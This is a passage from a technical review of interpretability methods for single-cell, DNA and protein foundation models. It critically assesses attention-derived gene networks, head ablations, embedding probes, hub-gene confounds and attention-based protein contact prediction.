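The simulation shows that the method can detect links between particular genes, even when indirect effects are strong. But it was an easy case, because Kendiukhov rescaled all the simulated genes to the same variance, which removed the feature that predicts best in real cells, and planted links strong enough to lift the AUROC from about 0.5 to nearly 1. It is still unknown how weak a real signal could be before the test missed it, when variance already gives an AUROC of 0.88. The simulation also did not involve Geneformer or scGPT, so it checks the statistics but not the extraction of attention.

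### Recovering curated links

Attention does better at recovering links from TRRUST. Among the 2,000 most variable genes in K562, the database lists 175 links. The AUROC for these links rose unevenly across Geneformer's layers, from 0.558 in the first to 0.691 in the second and 0.750 in layer 15, compared with 0.649 for correlation. For pairs of proteins that bind to each other, taken from the STRING database, the trend was roughly the opposite, and the AUROC fell from 0.640 in the first layer to about 0.5 in the last few. Kendiukhov describes this as a division of labor between early and late layers but calls the analysis exploratory.

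He also tested nine transcription factors that each had at least four known targets among the genes. For each factor, attention at layer 13 ranked the known targets above other genes more often than not, with an average AUROC of 0.654. In RPE1, the average over 54 factors was only 0.559, and scores varied widely between factors.

The choice of layer made a large difference. In 497 brain cells, averaging attention over all layers gave an AUROC of 0.543, while layer 13 alone gave 0.694. Picking the best of 18 layers after seeing the results could explain some of that gap, but layer 13 also scored 0.708 in K562, which was not used to choose the layer. Benchmarks that average all of Geneformer's heads, as *scPRINT* did, may therefore underestimate how well its attention matches known regulation. A low score can also reflect the reference used for scoring. In a comparison on similar brain data,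 the established methods GENIE3 and GRNBoost2 scored 0.523 and 0.526, about the same as attention.

Even a high AUROC doesn't yield a usable network here, because known links are so rare. In Kendiukhov's tests of scGPT on kidney cells, TRRUST listed 51 links among about 3.7 million candidate pairs. The AUROC was 0.86 with 200 cells and 0.93 with 3,000. He built a network from the 100 strongest targets of each of 1,930 genes, for a total of 193,000 links. Its F1 score, which combines the share of predicted links that are correct with the share of true links found, was about 0.0001. Even with all 51 known links in the network, F1 would have been only about 0.0005. Some of the other links may be real and missing from TRRUST, but a biologist can't use this score to identify them.

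### Stratifying by cell state

In all nine runs of the kidney tests, F1 also fell when the number of cells rose from 200 to 1,000. Kendiukhov attributes the fall to mixed cell types. Averaging over all cells dilutes a link that exists in only one cell type, so weaker links that exist in all cell types can outrank it.

His remedy, Cell-State Stratified Interpretability (CSSI), connects cells with similar embeddings, divides them into clusters, computes edge scores within each cluster, and combines the scores across clusters, usually by keeping the highest for each pair of genes. He reports that CSSI improved the recovery of TRRUST links in brain tissue by up to 1.85 times, with the best results at five to seven clusters. Taking the highest of several scores could by itself inflate the results, but the improvement disappeared when he assigned cells to clusters at random.

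The evidence that CSSI helps with attention is much weaker than the ratio of 1.85 suggests. That ratio appears in the preprint's supplement, in a table of simulated experiments. With 600 simulated cells in six states, and with the true states supplied to the method, F1 rose from 0.486 to 0.900. On data structured around eight types of blood cell, Kendiukhov recovered all 22 known links with CSSI and 19 without it, a ratio of 1.16. This improvement narrowly missed statistical significance after correction (p = 0.053).

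With real Geneformer attention from the 497 brain cells, the largest gain in AUROC was 0.060, at a layer that had started close to chance. Layer 13, the best layer, gained nothing. The published methods section also defines the scores within each cluster as rank correlations between genes, without using attention weights. When Kendiukhov held the number of kidney cells fixed and mixed in more cell types, correlation recovered known links better, the reverse of what his explanation would predict for correlation scores. He takes this as a sign that the dilution affects attention specifically, but then correlations are an odd choice for demonstrating the remedy. CSSI is a reasonable way to look for links that exist only in some cell types, and the simulations support that use, but the figure of 1.85 is not an estimate of how much CSSI improves a network read from attention.

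### Expression level and co-expression

Two of Kendiukhov's controls appear to support opposite explanations of why attention matches TRRUST. In K562, removing the part of each edge score that the genes' expression features could predict lowered the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.54, a loss of about 76 per cent of the signal above chance. Correlation scores lost only about 9 per cent under the same treatment. The other control held the correlation between the two genes' expression levels constant. The association between attention and TRRUST membership then fell only from 0.363 to 0.353, keeping 97 per cent of its original value.

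The two controls test different explanations for the signal. For example, attention might be high whenever both genes are strongly expressed, whatever the relationship between them, and TRRUST might contain more links between strongly expressed genes because those genes are easier to study. Holding correlation constant would then leave the signal almost intact, since strongly expressed pairs would still have both higher attention and more links in TRRUST. The signal would disappear among pairs with the same expression levels.

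The 97 per cent is therefore good evidence that attention doesn't merely duplicate co-expression, but weak evidence that it reflects regulation, because properties of the individual genes could account for most of the match. The number of links per gene also matters, since randomly rewiring the network while keeping each gene's number of links lowered the AUROC only from 0.66 to 0.63.

The preprint's full title says that attention captures co-expression "rather than unique regulatory signal". The first half of that claim conflicts with the result of the control for co-expression. Kendiukhov concedes in the supplement that it would be more precise to say that attention captures structured biological signals, including regulatory ones, which are redundant with gene-level features for predicting perturbation effects. The published title claims only that edge scores from attention "add no incremental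 value over gene-level features" for predicting the targets of a perturbation, which is what the regressions in K562 and RPE1 tested.

### Removing attention heads

Kendiukhov also tested the effect of removing attention heads from Geneformer. He ranked the model's 324 heads by how well each one recovered TRRUST links, set the output of the highest-ranked heads to zero, and recalculated the AUROC for CRISPR targets. Removing the top 50 heads lowered the AUROC from 0.704 to 0.701, which was not statistically significant, while removing 20 random heads lowered it significantly, to 0.697. He concludes that the heads with the most regulatory information matter less than random ones, and that the model spreads the relevant computation redundantly over the whole network.

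This conclusion depends on what the AUROC measures. According to the methods section, the edge scores come from layer 13, and the baseline of 0.704 is the score for that layer. A transformer computes its layers in order, so changing a later layer can't affect the attention weights at layer 13. Changing layer 13's own feed-forward network can't affect them either, because the model computes attention first.

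| What Kendiukhov altered | AUROC afterwards | Could it change attention at layer 13? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.704 | – |
| Top 5 heads by TRRUST score | 0.704 | Only through heads in earlier layers |
| Top 50 heads by TRRUST score | 0.701 | Only through heads in earlier layers |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 | Yes, since most heads are in earlier layers |
| 50 random heads | 0.704 | Yes, since most heads are in earlier layers |
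| All 18 heads of layer 14 | 0.704 (no change at all) | No |
| Feed-forward network of layer 15 | 0.704 (no change at all) | No |
| Feed-forward networks of layers 13 to 15 | 0.704 (no change at all) | No |
| Feed-forward network of layer 8 | 0.699 | Yes |

The results fit this explanation closely. In Kendiukhov's tables, every alteration confined to later stages of the network changed the AUROC by 0.0000. Turning off the feed-forward network of layer 8, which does feed into layer 13, lowered it by 0.005. The exact zeros would have occurred however important the later layers were, so they are not the evidence of redundancy he takes them to be.

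The comparison between highly ranked and random heads has a related problem. About 70 per cent of the heads are before layer 13, so most randomly chosen heads can influence the score. The heads that best match TRRUST are probably concentrated in later layers, where attention as a whole matches TRRUST best, and many of them could not have influenced the score. Removing 20 random heads caused a drop, but removing 50 did not, so the drop may depend on which heads were drawn. A fair control would have picked random heads from the same layers as the ranked ones.

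Kendiukhov also tried a gentler intervention that keeps a head's value vectors but gives every gene the same attention weight. Applying this to the top 10 heads left the AUROC at 0.703, and applying it to 10 random heads lowered it by about 0.003. This test has the same limitation, because equalizing the weights in a layer after layer 13 can't change the score.

To check that the interventions had an effect, he measured how far they shifted the model's internal vectors and its output, which is the set of scores with which Geneformer predicts a hidden gene. Altering the top-ranked heads shifted the output 23 times as much as altering the same number of random heads. He uses this to show that the lack of effect on the AUROC was real. But it is also the only measurement of what the heads contribute to the output in these experiments, and by that measure the heads that match TRRUST mattered far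 more than random ones. Part of the difference may arise because later heads are closer to the output. The experiment also doesn't show whether the shift made the predictions better or worse.

The ablations are thus causal evidence about the attention map at layer 13, but they don't establish which parts of Geneformer its predictions depend on. Testing that would require measuring the model's predictions before and after each ablation, for example how often it fills in a hidden gene correctly.

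Kendiukhov inferred from the ablations that the useful information might be in the value vectors. To test this, he took the weighted average of value vectors that each head produces for each gene, and scored pairs of genes by the cosine similarity of their averages. These scores reached an AUROC of 0.587 for CRISPR targets, well below the raw attention weights. But cosine similarity measures whether two genes receive similar information from the rest of the cell, rather than whether one contributes information to the other. A score that combines each weight with the value it multiplies might still do better.

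### The scGPT experiments

The published paper repeats the head ablations in scGPT, which has 96 heads, but scores them against TRRUST links instead of CRISPR targets. In one version, Kendiukhov left some heads out when averaging stored attention weights. Leaving out the 50 best-matching heads lowered the AUROC by only 0.002 to 0.003 from a baseline of about 0.707. This did not change the model, so the result shows only that the remaining heads match TRRUST about as well on average.

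The other version disables heads while scGPT runs, so the effects carry through to all later layers. This had much larger effects than in Geneformer:

| Tissue | AUROC before | Change without the top 20 heads | Average change without 20 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immune | 0.799 | −0.039 | −0.063 |
| Kidney | 0.795 | −0.046 | −0.077 |
| Brain | 0.781 | −0.101 | −0.067 |

Results for the random heads varied widely between draws, with standard deviations of 0.041 to 0.054, so none of the differences between top-ranked and random heads is distinguishable from noise. This is better evidence than the Geneformer ablations provide that no small group of heads holds the regulatory signal. However, it supports a more limited claim, because disabling a fifth of the heads clearly reduced the match with TRRUST. The experiment also used only 100 cells per tissue and, like the others, measured attention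 weights, not predictions.

Redundancy in the model could hide the importance of individual parts. If two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little, even though removing both may change a lot. An analysis in the preprint's supplement suggests that interactions between components are common in scGPT. Kendiukhov compared the effect of intervening on many components at once with the sum of their separate effects. The two differed by more than measurement error could explain in 10 of 16 comparisons across three tissues. Ranking components by their separate effects can therefore be misleading.

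The supplement also directly compares the effects of interventions inside scGPT with four sets of CRISPR results. After adjustment for confounders and correction for multiple tests, only the set from cells measured 13 days after the perturbation showed significant agreement, with a rank correlation of 0.20. The set from the same study measured after seven days did not. In T cells, adjusting for confounders changed the correlation from −0.33, which would mean that scGPT's effects ran opposite to the real ones, to 0.004.

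## Embedding probes and six readouts set against matched controls

Kendiukhov's experiments mostly concerned attention weights, which control how a model mixes its inputs. The results of that mixing are in the embeddings, the vectors that represent a gene, a cell or a stretch of DNA. Researchers usually examine embeddings with probes, small classifiers or regressions that predict a known property from the vector.

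### How a probe works and what it can decode

To train a probe for cell type, a researcher runs labeled cells through the network, stores one vector per cell, fits the probe to some of the vectors and tests it on the rest. The network's own parameters stay frozen. For a numerical property, a linear probe computes

ŷ = w·a + b

where a is the embedding, w holds one weight per coordinate and b is a constant. Ordinary least squares picks the w and b that minimise the squared error on the training cells. With w = (0.5, −1) and b = 3, a cell whose embedding is (2, 1) gets a prediction of 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 + 3 = 3. For categories, logistic regression turns similar weighted sums into probabilities. The usual score for a numerical property is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. The weights also define a direction in the embedding space, the one along which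 the prediction rises fastest, and it is tempting to conclude that the model stores the property there.

Probes have recovered many biological properties. In *Beyond Gene Reconstruction* (2026), linear probes on scGPT's cell embeddings identified cell types with an average accuracy of 77 per cent over ten datasets. In *GENEB* (2026), Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov fitted logistic regressions to the frozen embeddings of 40 DNA models on 100 tasks. Promoters (where transcription of a gene starts), protein-coding sequence and the species of origin were among the easier properties to decode, and DNA methylation was among the hardest. With a single labeled example per class, the probes kept 39 per cent of their full-data score on promoters but fell almost to chance on methylation. Ledneva and colleagues link the robust results to broad features of sequence composition, such as the share of G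 and C, which can be calculated without a model.

A low probe score is weak evidence that a model lacks the information. In *Frozen but Not Always Accessible*, Datta, Shatabda and Rahman (2026) compared probes with models that other researchers had fine-tuned for each task. The probes reached 95 to 100 per cent of the fine-tuned score on promoters, but only 60 to 88 per cent on splice sites, where the cell cuts and rejoins RNA. A splice site depends on a few letters at an exact position, and averaging the token vectors over a whole sequence can dilute that signal. Datta and colleagues found some of the signal in individual tokens and earlier layers.

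Probes on single-cell models partly decode which genes the sequencing detected. Zhang, Yang and Li (2026), in *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?*, gave every detected gene in a cell the same expression value and refitted the probes. In scGPT and another pretrained model, scFoundation, the cell-type probes kept 98 to 101 per cent of their advantage over a version with scrambled gene identities, and probes for cell-surface proteins kept 97 to 99 per cent. About two thirds of the non-zero entries in the paper's tissue data were single RNA molecules, which helps to explain these results.

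*Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category* (2026) used probes to test frozen embeddings from Geneformer, scGPT and UCE on two Perturb-seq datasets, against criteria fixed in advance. The results were better than random features could explain, but no model met the strong criterion for beating a baseline computed from gene expression.

### Why a model may not use what a probe decodes

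A probe may score well partly because it has learned the task itself. A probe for parts of speech, for example, can memorise which words are nouns. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard check, a control task in which each word gets a random label. If the probe learns the random labels nearly as well as the real ones, its score is little evidence of what the model has learned. As *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) notes, a high score may also reflect the network's architecture or information already present in the input, so an untrained network is another useful comparison.

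Even information that the model computed itself may have no further effect on its output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined a vision model that counts objects in images. In the final layers, a probe could decode the count from the image patches that contained objects, but altering those patches no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, altering the same patches changed the answer, although the count was only weakly decodable from them.

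The fitting procedure can also pick the wrong direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analyzed a probe along the principal components of the embeddings, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the embeddings vary along them. The weight on each direction is

w = c / (s² + λ/n)

where c is the direction's covariance with the target, s² is its variance, n is the number of examples, and λ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary least squares sets λ to zero, and ridge regression uses a positive λ. Suppose one direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the target, while another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Least squares gives them weights of 0.25 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the direction in which the embeddings barely vary. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become 0.24 and 0.01, and the order reverses.

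Emneby and colleagues confirmed the effect in the language model Llama-2-7B, using a probe for people's birth years. They replaced one person's value along the probe direction with another's and checked whether the predicted decade changed to match. With the least-squares probe, the squared error was 13.7, the same as with no replacement, while the best ridge probe reduced it to 7.1. Testing a probe on unseen examples doesn't always reveal the problem. In a small transformer whose correct outputs they could calculate exactly, the least-squares probe predicted unseen examples better than the ridge probe did, but replacing values along its direction had almost no effect.

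### Swapping cell state between cells

Zhang and colleagues applied this kind of test to models of gene expression. They first worked out what the models compute when they predict a hidden gene. Their approximation for gene g in cell c is

ŷ = μ_g + b_g + v_g1·u_c1 + v_g2·u_c2 + v_g3·u_c3

where μ_g is the gene's average in that dataset and b_g is a fixed correction for the gene. The three u values are the same for every gene in the cell, and the v values determine how strongly each gene responds to them. Zhang and colleagues call the u values the cell state.

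They fitted the formula to "controlled" Transformers trained from scratch on about 200,000 cells from ten tissue datasets. It accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in the predictions beyond the dataset averages, nearly as much as independently trained copies of the network shared with each other (84 per cent). The main component of the cell state was sequencing depth, measured by the number of genes detected per cell. In pretrained scGPT, the cell state explained 47 per cent of what the fixed corrections left unexplained, compared with 76 per cent in the controlled model on the same datasets, and cell type mattered more than depth.

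A linear probe recovered the cell state from layer 5 of the controlled Transformers with an R² of 0.87. In untrained networks the figure was already 0.51, so much of the information reaches the probe without any learning. To find out whether predictions depend on the directions that the probe identifies, Zhang and colleagues swapped the state between cells:

1. Run cells A and B through the network and record the vectors of their visible genes at one layer.
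2. Separate each vector into its component along the three probe directions and everything else.
3. Replace A's component along the probe directions with B's, and leave the rest of A's vector alone. For a single direction v of length 1, the new vector is a_A + (v·a_B − v·a_A)v.
4. Run the remaining layers and measure how far the predictions have moved from A's original output towards B's.

With a_A = (1, 5), a_B = (4, 2) and v = (1, 0), the new vector is (4, 5).

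Swapping the entire vectors transferred 89 per cent of the difference in output. Swapping along the probe directions transferred 0.23 per cent, less than the 0.53 per cent transferred by swapping along three random dimensions. If the network predicted 10 for a gene in cell A and 20 in cell B, the full swap would change A's prediction to about 18.9, the probe swap to about 10.02 and the random swap to about 10.05.

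The network does respond to the cell state itself. When Zhang and colleagues lowered each cell's depth by randomly removing half of its visible RNA counts, the predictions shifted considerably. Their formula predicted these shifts with an R² of 0.78 (0.47 in scGPT). So the information affects the output, but not through the directions the probe found.

The analysis by Emneby and colleagues suggests a possible reason. If the probe for cell state had little or no penalty on large weights, it could have picked directions with almost no variance. The 0.23 per cent would then show that this probe failed, while a better direction might still exist. Zhang and colleagues looked for better directions by training them to maximise the transfer. Some transferred more than the full vectors did, but the same happened in untrained networks, where the figure reached 172 per cent. The swap results apply only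 to the controlled Transformers, so they don't show how pretrained scGPT represents cell state.

### Depth and batch in cell embeddings

A probe can find a property even if that property accounts for a tiny part of the variation in the embeddings. Zhang and colleagues found that the variation in the controlled Transformers' embeddings was largely due to depth, and that a simple linear summary of which genes were detected identified cell types better than the embeddings did. Pretrained scGPT's embeddings were less dominated by depth and identified cell types better than the same kind of summary.

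| Measure | Controlled Transformers | Pretrained scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in embeddings explained by depth | 54% or 87%, depending on the training target | 17% |
| F1 for cell types from embeddings | 0.64–0.66 | 0.81 |
| F1 for cell types from detected genes alone | 0.73 | 0.67 |

The scGPT results come from five of the datasets and a different protocol, so only the comparisons within each column are reliable.

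Batch effects are differences that arise because laboratories process samples at different times or with different equipment. Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*, tested how much batch effects shape the embeddings of Geneformer and scGPT without further training. They used five human datasets and measured whether cells of the same type grouped together and whether cells from different batches mixed. The baselines were two established tools, Harmony and scVI, and the 2,000 genes whose expression varied most.

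The list of variable genes separated cell types better than either foundation model, Geneformer or scGPT. On pancreas data from five sources, Geneformer's embeddings grouped cells mainly by batch and showed little information about cell type. scGPT separated some types, but batch still explained the main structure. In all five datasets, batch explained a larger share of the variation in Geneformer's embeddings than in the original data. Pretraining helped scGPT, since its median score was higher than that of a randomly initialised version. However, the version trained on 33 million cells from many tissues did slightly worse than one trained on 10.3 million blood and bone marrow cells.

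Harmony and scVI had two advantages in the comparison, because both receive the batch labels and Kedzierska and colleagues fitted them to each dataset. The variable genes had neither advantage. However, scGPT's pretraining data included two of the five datasets, and Geneformer's included part of one.

These results are compatible with the good probe scores for scGPT. A probe uses labels to find whatever direction separates the cell types, even if batch effects dominate the rest of the embedding. Clustering without labels instead groups cells by their largest differences, and a biologist exploring unlabeled tissue has to rely on clustering.

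Later work has broadly confirmed that simple methods are competitive. *Parameter-free representations outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks* (Souza and Mehta, 2026) used careful normalization and linear methods to match or nearly match the best published results, and outperformed foundation models on cell types and organisms absent from training. The results depend on the task, though. *Evaluating the Utilities of Foundation Models in Single‐Cell Data Analysis* compared ten models on eight tasks and found no advantage over specialised tools in correcting batch effects, but Geneformer predicted gene function better than classical models.

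### Hub genes in attention scores

An attention head can match TRRUST simply by favouring hub genes, which have many recorded links. Take a head that gives the following weights among a transcription factor H and two other genes, S and T:

| Attending gene | H | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| S | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| T | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

All three rows are the same, so the head's attention weights don't depend on which gene is attending. Averaging the two directions gives edge scores of 0.4 for H and S, 0.4 for H and T, and 0.2 for S and T. If TRRUST lists S and T as targets of H, both true pairs score higher than the false one, and the AUROC is 1.

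Zhang and colleagues separate the two sources of such a score with the formula

A_ij = m_i + m_j + R_ij

where A_ij is the attention between genes i and j, m is a value for each gene, and R is what remains for the particular pair. Here m is 0.3 for H and 0.1 for S and T. These values reproduce all the averaged scores exactly (0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 and 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2), so R is zero for every pair and has an AUROC of 0.5. The perfect score came entirely from H being a hub. If H regulated S but not T, the head would still give both pairs 0.4.

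In the controlled Transformers, Zhang and colleagues tested 715 TRRUST links against unlinked pairs of similarly frequent genes. The gene values from the best head reached an AUROC of 0.80, while the pairwise remainder stayed near chance, with medians over heads of 0.51 to 0.53. Comparing the best head with medians somewhat exaggerates the contrast. With all heads averaged, the gene values scored about 0.64 and the complete attention scores 0.65 to 0.66, which leaves little for the pairwise remainder to explain. Co-expression scored 0.64.

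Scoring pairs by their genes' number of TRRUST links separated the true pairs from the others almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.996. This score can't be used to find new links, because its counts come from the same database that defines the true pairs. But it shows that matching genes by frequency still leaves a large difference in link counts between the true pairs and the others, which a score can exploit. Kendiukhov's rewiring test on Geneformer pointed to the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues didn't report this split for pretrained scGPT.

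A predictor can remain accurate under a matched control. Zhang and colleagues also analyzed 14,734 pairs of a promoter and an enhancer, a stretch of DNA that can raise a gene's activity from a distance. CRISPRi experiments had tested whether each enhancer affects the gene. The similarity of the two elements' vectors in ChromFound, a model of DNA accessibility in single cells, predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.87, and the distance between them along the DNA did about as well (0.88). When true and false pairs had similar distances, both AUROCs fell to about 0.53, while that of a score based on chromatin activity went from 0.78 to 0.80.

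### Deletion, integrated gradients and learned features

Zhang and colleagues also applied in silico deletion, the method Geneformer's developers used, to the controlled Transformers and scGPT. They tried to predict the size of each embedding shift from three simple properties: how often the gene appears across cells, its expression level, and the number of visible genes in the cell. These properties explained 93 to 96 per cent of the variation in untrained networks when the cell embedding was an average over genes, and 27 to 49 per cent after training.

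The rest may include real biology. In simulated data with 40 planted transcription factors, the deletion shift identified them with an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.52 for gene frequency. When the simulated expression values carried no information about regulation, deletion did worse than frequency. So a gene ranking based on deletions can contain a useful signal, but it must first be corrected for gene frequency.

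Integrated gradients estimates how much each part of the input contributes to a prediction. It moves in small steps from a neutral baseline to the real input, then multiplies each coordinate's total change by its average gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to that coordinate. In a model that adds a vector for the gene's identity to one for its expression value, both vectors have the same gradient. Suppose that, in one coordinate, identity is 3 away from its baseline, value is 1 away, and the average gradient is 2. The contributions are then 6 for identity and 2 for value, so 75 per cent of the total is attributed to identity even if it contains no information.

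Zhang and colleagues showed that this happens in practice by training controlled models in which gene identities changed at random on every pass, so they could not help with the prediction. Integrated gradients still assigned 75 to 95 per cent of the attribution to identity. In pretrained scGPT, identity's share was 68 to 82 per cent, but nobody knows the correct figure there, and Zhang and colleagues draw no conclusion about how scGPT uses the two kinds of input.

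Zhang and colleagues also checked sparse autoencoders, which break an embedding into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers often interpret a feature by testing whether its top genes share a known pathway. As a control, they used random directions in the embedding space and set negative values to zero.

| Model and layer | Autoencoder features linked to a pathway | Random directions linked to a pathway |
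|---|---|---|
| Controlled, layer 3 | 9.0% | 39.1% |
| Controlled, layer 6 | 12.6% | 39.8% |
| scGPT, layer 6 | 40.4% | 43.3% |
| scGPT, layer 12 | 35.1% | 50.5% |

Fewer than 5 per cent of the autoencoder's features reappeared when it was retrained. A pathway label therefore doesn't show that a feature is better than an arbitrary direction, although longer training might produce more stable features.

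The gene table, which stores a fixed vector for each gene before the model processes any cell, gave similar results. In scGPT, the similarity of two genes' vectors predicted with an AUROC of 0.595 whether the genes shared a biological process in the Gene Ontology, compared with 0.602 for vectors computed directly from which genes occur together in cells. In the controlled models, the gene tables had barely moved from their random starting values, so they held little learned structure to interpret.

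### Regulatory signal in the residual stream

Kendiukhov (2026) reports a more positive result in *Residual-stream geometry of single-cell foundation models*. For each of four tissue datasets, he ran 256 cells through pretrained scGPT and averaged each gene's residual-stream vector over the cells at each of the 12 layers. He then subtracted the average vector of all genes and calculated the cosine similarity between each transcription factor and each candidate target.

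Kendiukhov tested whether these similarities help to recognise TRRUST links. The baseline was a logistic regression on the mean expression, variance and detection rate of both genes. He added the 12 similarities to this baseline and measured the gain in AUROC, using three unlinked pairs for every true link. He also repeated the test with stricter splits, in which the training and test pairs shared no transcription factors, no targets, or none of either.

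| Dataset | Baseline AUROC | With similarities | Gain | Gain, no shared factor | Gain, no shared target | Gain, neither shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney | 0.505 | 0.627 | 0.122 | 0.135 | 0.116 | 0.003 |
| Immune | 0.649 | 0.691 | 0.042 | 0.074 | 0.031 | 0.000 |
| Lung | 0.575 | 0.603 | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.001 |
| Second lung dataset | 0.581 | 0.607 | 0.027 | 0.013 | 0.024 | 0.002 |

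Several controls support the main gain. In kidney, only one of 40 random relabelings of the pairs produced a gain as large as the real one, and shuffling the similarities among pairs eliminated the gain. Kendiukhov chose his method on the kidney and immune data, then applied it unchanged to both lung datasets and obtained similar gains. Adding the similarities to a model that already included co-expression and GENIE3 scores improved it by 0.023 to 0.085.

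The study partly addresses the objection about hub genes. When unlinked pairs were matched to the true ones by number of TRRUST links, a single-layer version of the score still gained 0.147 in kidney and 0.020 to 0.035 in the other datasets. However, the matching used only five broad groups, so some differences between hubs and other genes probably remained.

The last column of the table is harder to explain if the similarities carry information about particular pairs. The regression isn't given gene names, so if high similarity marked regulation in general, it should also do so for new genes. The gain persisted when the training and test pairs shared either factors or targets, but disappeared when they shared neither. This would happen if the similarities helped mainly by characterising individual genes, such as a factor with many targets. A shortage of data probably isn't the reason, because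 the first lung dataset has 32,780 pairs. Kendiukhov points out that the baseline also fell to about 0.50 in this test and suggests that the task is nearly intractable for any set of features. He accepts that the method can't predict links among entirely unseen genes.

His Geneformer results also raise doubt about what the network contributes. He obtained gains of 0.039 to 0.048 in the immune and lung datasets using only the fixed gene vectors, before the model had processed any cells, and 0.037 to 0.057 using all 18 layers. The sets of genes differed somewhat, but processing actual cells seems to have added little. The study has no untrained network as a control. It also doesn't compare the similarities with those from gene co-occurrence vectors, which did as well as scGPT's gene table in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

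Kendiukhov could also identify the regulator in a linked pair of genes, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90. This relied on recognising which gene looked more like a transcription factor, information that a list of known transcription factors would also provide.

None of these tests altered the model or a cell, so they don't show whether scGPT uses the similarities in its predictions or whether any newly suggested link is real. Kendiukhov proposes using the scores to re-rank candidate links before an experiment. A quarter of the pairs in the full set were true links. Among the 50 highest-ranked pairs in each dataset, true links were 1.6 to 2.1 times as common, making up about 40 to 52 per cent. True links are far rarer in a realistic search, so the same relative improvement would yield far fewer correct candidates.

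## Attention maps in models of DNA, proteins and tissue images

Attention maps are hard to test against gene networks, partly because nobody has a complete list of the true links. Proteins are easier in this respect. A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. A structure determined in the laboratory shows which residues touch, so researchers can check an entire attention map against physical measurements.

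### Residue contacts from attention

Protein language models are trained to fill in hidden residues in amino-acid sequences, without data on protein structure. In *BERTology Meets Biology*, Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020) examined whether the models' attention weights link residues in contact, meaning within 8 ångströms of each other in the folded protein but at least six positions apart in the chain. For each attention head in five models, they calculated the share of weights above 0.3 that linked two residues in contact. In the best head of each model, this share was between 44 and 63 per cent, while contacts made up 1.3 per cent of all residue pairs.

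Distance along the chain could explain some of that gap. Residues six positions apart touch more often than residues 200 apart, so an attention head that attends mostly to nearby positions would exceed the 1.3 per cent without any information about the fold. Vig and colleagues describe their analyses as "purely associative".

Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, turned attention maps into a contact predictor and scored long-range pairs, at least 24 positions apart, separately. Their method has four steps:

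1. Run a sequence through the protein model ESM-1b and store the attention maps of its 660 heads.
2. Make each map symmetric by combining the weights in the two directions.
3. Subtract from each score the value that the two residues' overall totals would predict. This is the average product correction, F_ij − F_i·F_j/F, where F_i and F_j are the totals for the two residues and F is the total of the whole map.
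4. Feed the corrected scores for each pair of residues into a logistic regression that estimates the probability of a contact. Rao and colleagues trained it on 20 proteins, with a penalty that left 102 of the 660 heads in use.

The third step addresses the hub problem in gene networks. In the toy example with a hub gene H, the averaged scores were 0.4 for H and S and 0.2 for S and T, although the head had no information about particular pairs. The totals are 1.4 for H, 0.8 each for S and T, and 3 for the whole matrix. The corrected scores are 0.4 − 1.4 × 0.8/3 ≈ 0.03 and 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.8/3 ≈ −0.01, so the correction removes most of the difference, which averaging heads alone does not.

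Rao and colleagues tested the predictor on 14,842 proteins and compared it with Gremlin, an established method that fits a separate statistical model to each family of related sequences. For a protein of length L, the table gives the share of the L highest-ranked long-range pairs that are in contact.

| Method | Correct contacts |
|---|---|
| Gremlin, using ESM-1b's training sequences | 31.3% |
| Gremlin, using larger, optimised sets of related sequences | 39.3% |
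| Best single head of ESM-1b | 29.3% |
| Average of the ten best heads | 38.5% |
| Regression trained on Gremlin's predictions, without structures | 39.9% |
| Regression trained on 20 structures | 41.1% |

Twenty structures are far too few for a regression to learn how proteins fold, so the information must already be in the attention maps. The regression mainly identifies which heads contain it. Some apparent errors were informative. For example, one predicted contact was between two copies of the protein that bind to each other, rather than within a single copy.

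Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, later simplified the method by averaging a few heads, chosen with as few as ten labeled proteins, instead of fitting a regression. However, precision fell by 30 to 36 percentage points on proteins unlike those in the models' training data. Thorstenson notes that the new proteins may be harder, so overlap with the training data could have inflated earlier scores by at most that much. The signal also collapsed in two models that read sequences in only one direction.

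### Why coevolution makes contacts visible

Suppose a positively charged residue touches a negatively charged one, and their attraction stabilises the protein's fold. A mutation that reverses one charge damages the protein, and a second mutation that reverses the other can repair it. The two positions therefore tend to change together across thousands of related proteins. A model that has to predict the residue at one position will do better if it uses the residue at the other, which attention lets it do directly.

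If residue A touches B and B touches C, A and C may vary together even if they don't touch. Gremlin fits all pairs jointly, so it gives A and C little weight once the other two links explain their correlation.

Statistical association is weaker evidence of mechanism in gene expression than in protein sequences. Coevolving residues are often in contact, whereas two genes whose expression rises and falls together may only be active in the same cell type. A symmetric score is also enough to describe a contact, which has no direction, but it can't show which of two genes regulates the other.

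An accurate contact map doesn't show that a model has learned the physics of folding. In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) tested structure predictors, including one based on the protein model ESM-2, on 18 protein variants that lack part of a folded region and are probably unstable. The predictors generally gave each variant the same shape as the matching part of the complete protein. The predicted structure for a myoglobin variant missing two helices left water-repelling residues exposed where the helices should have been.

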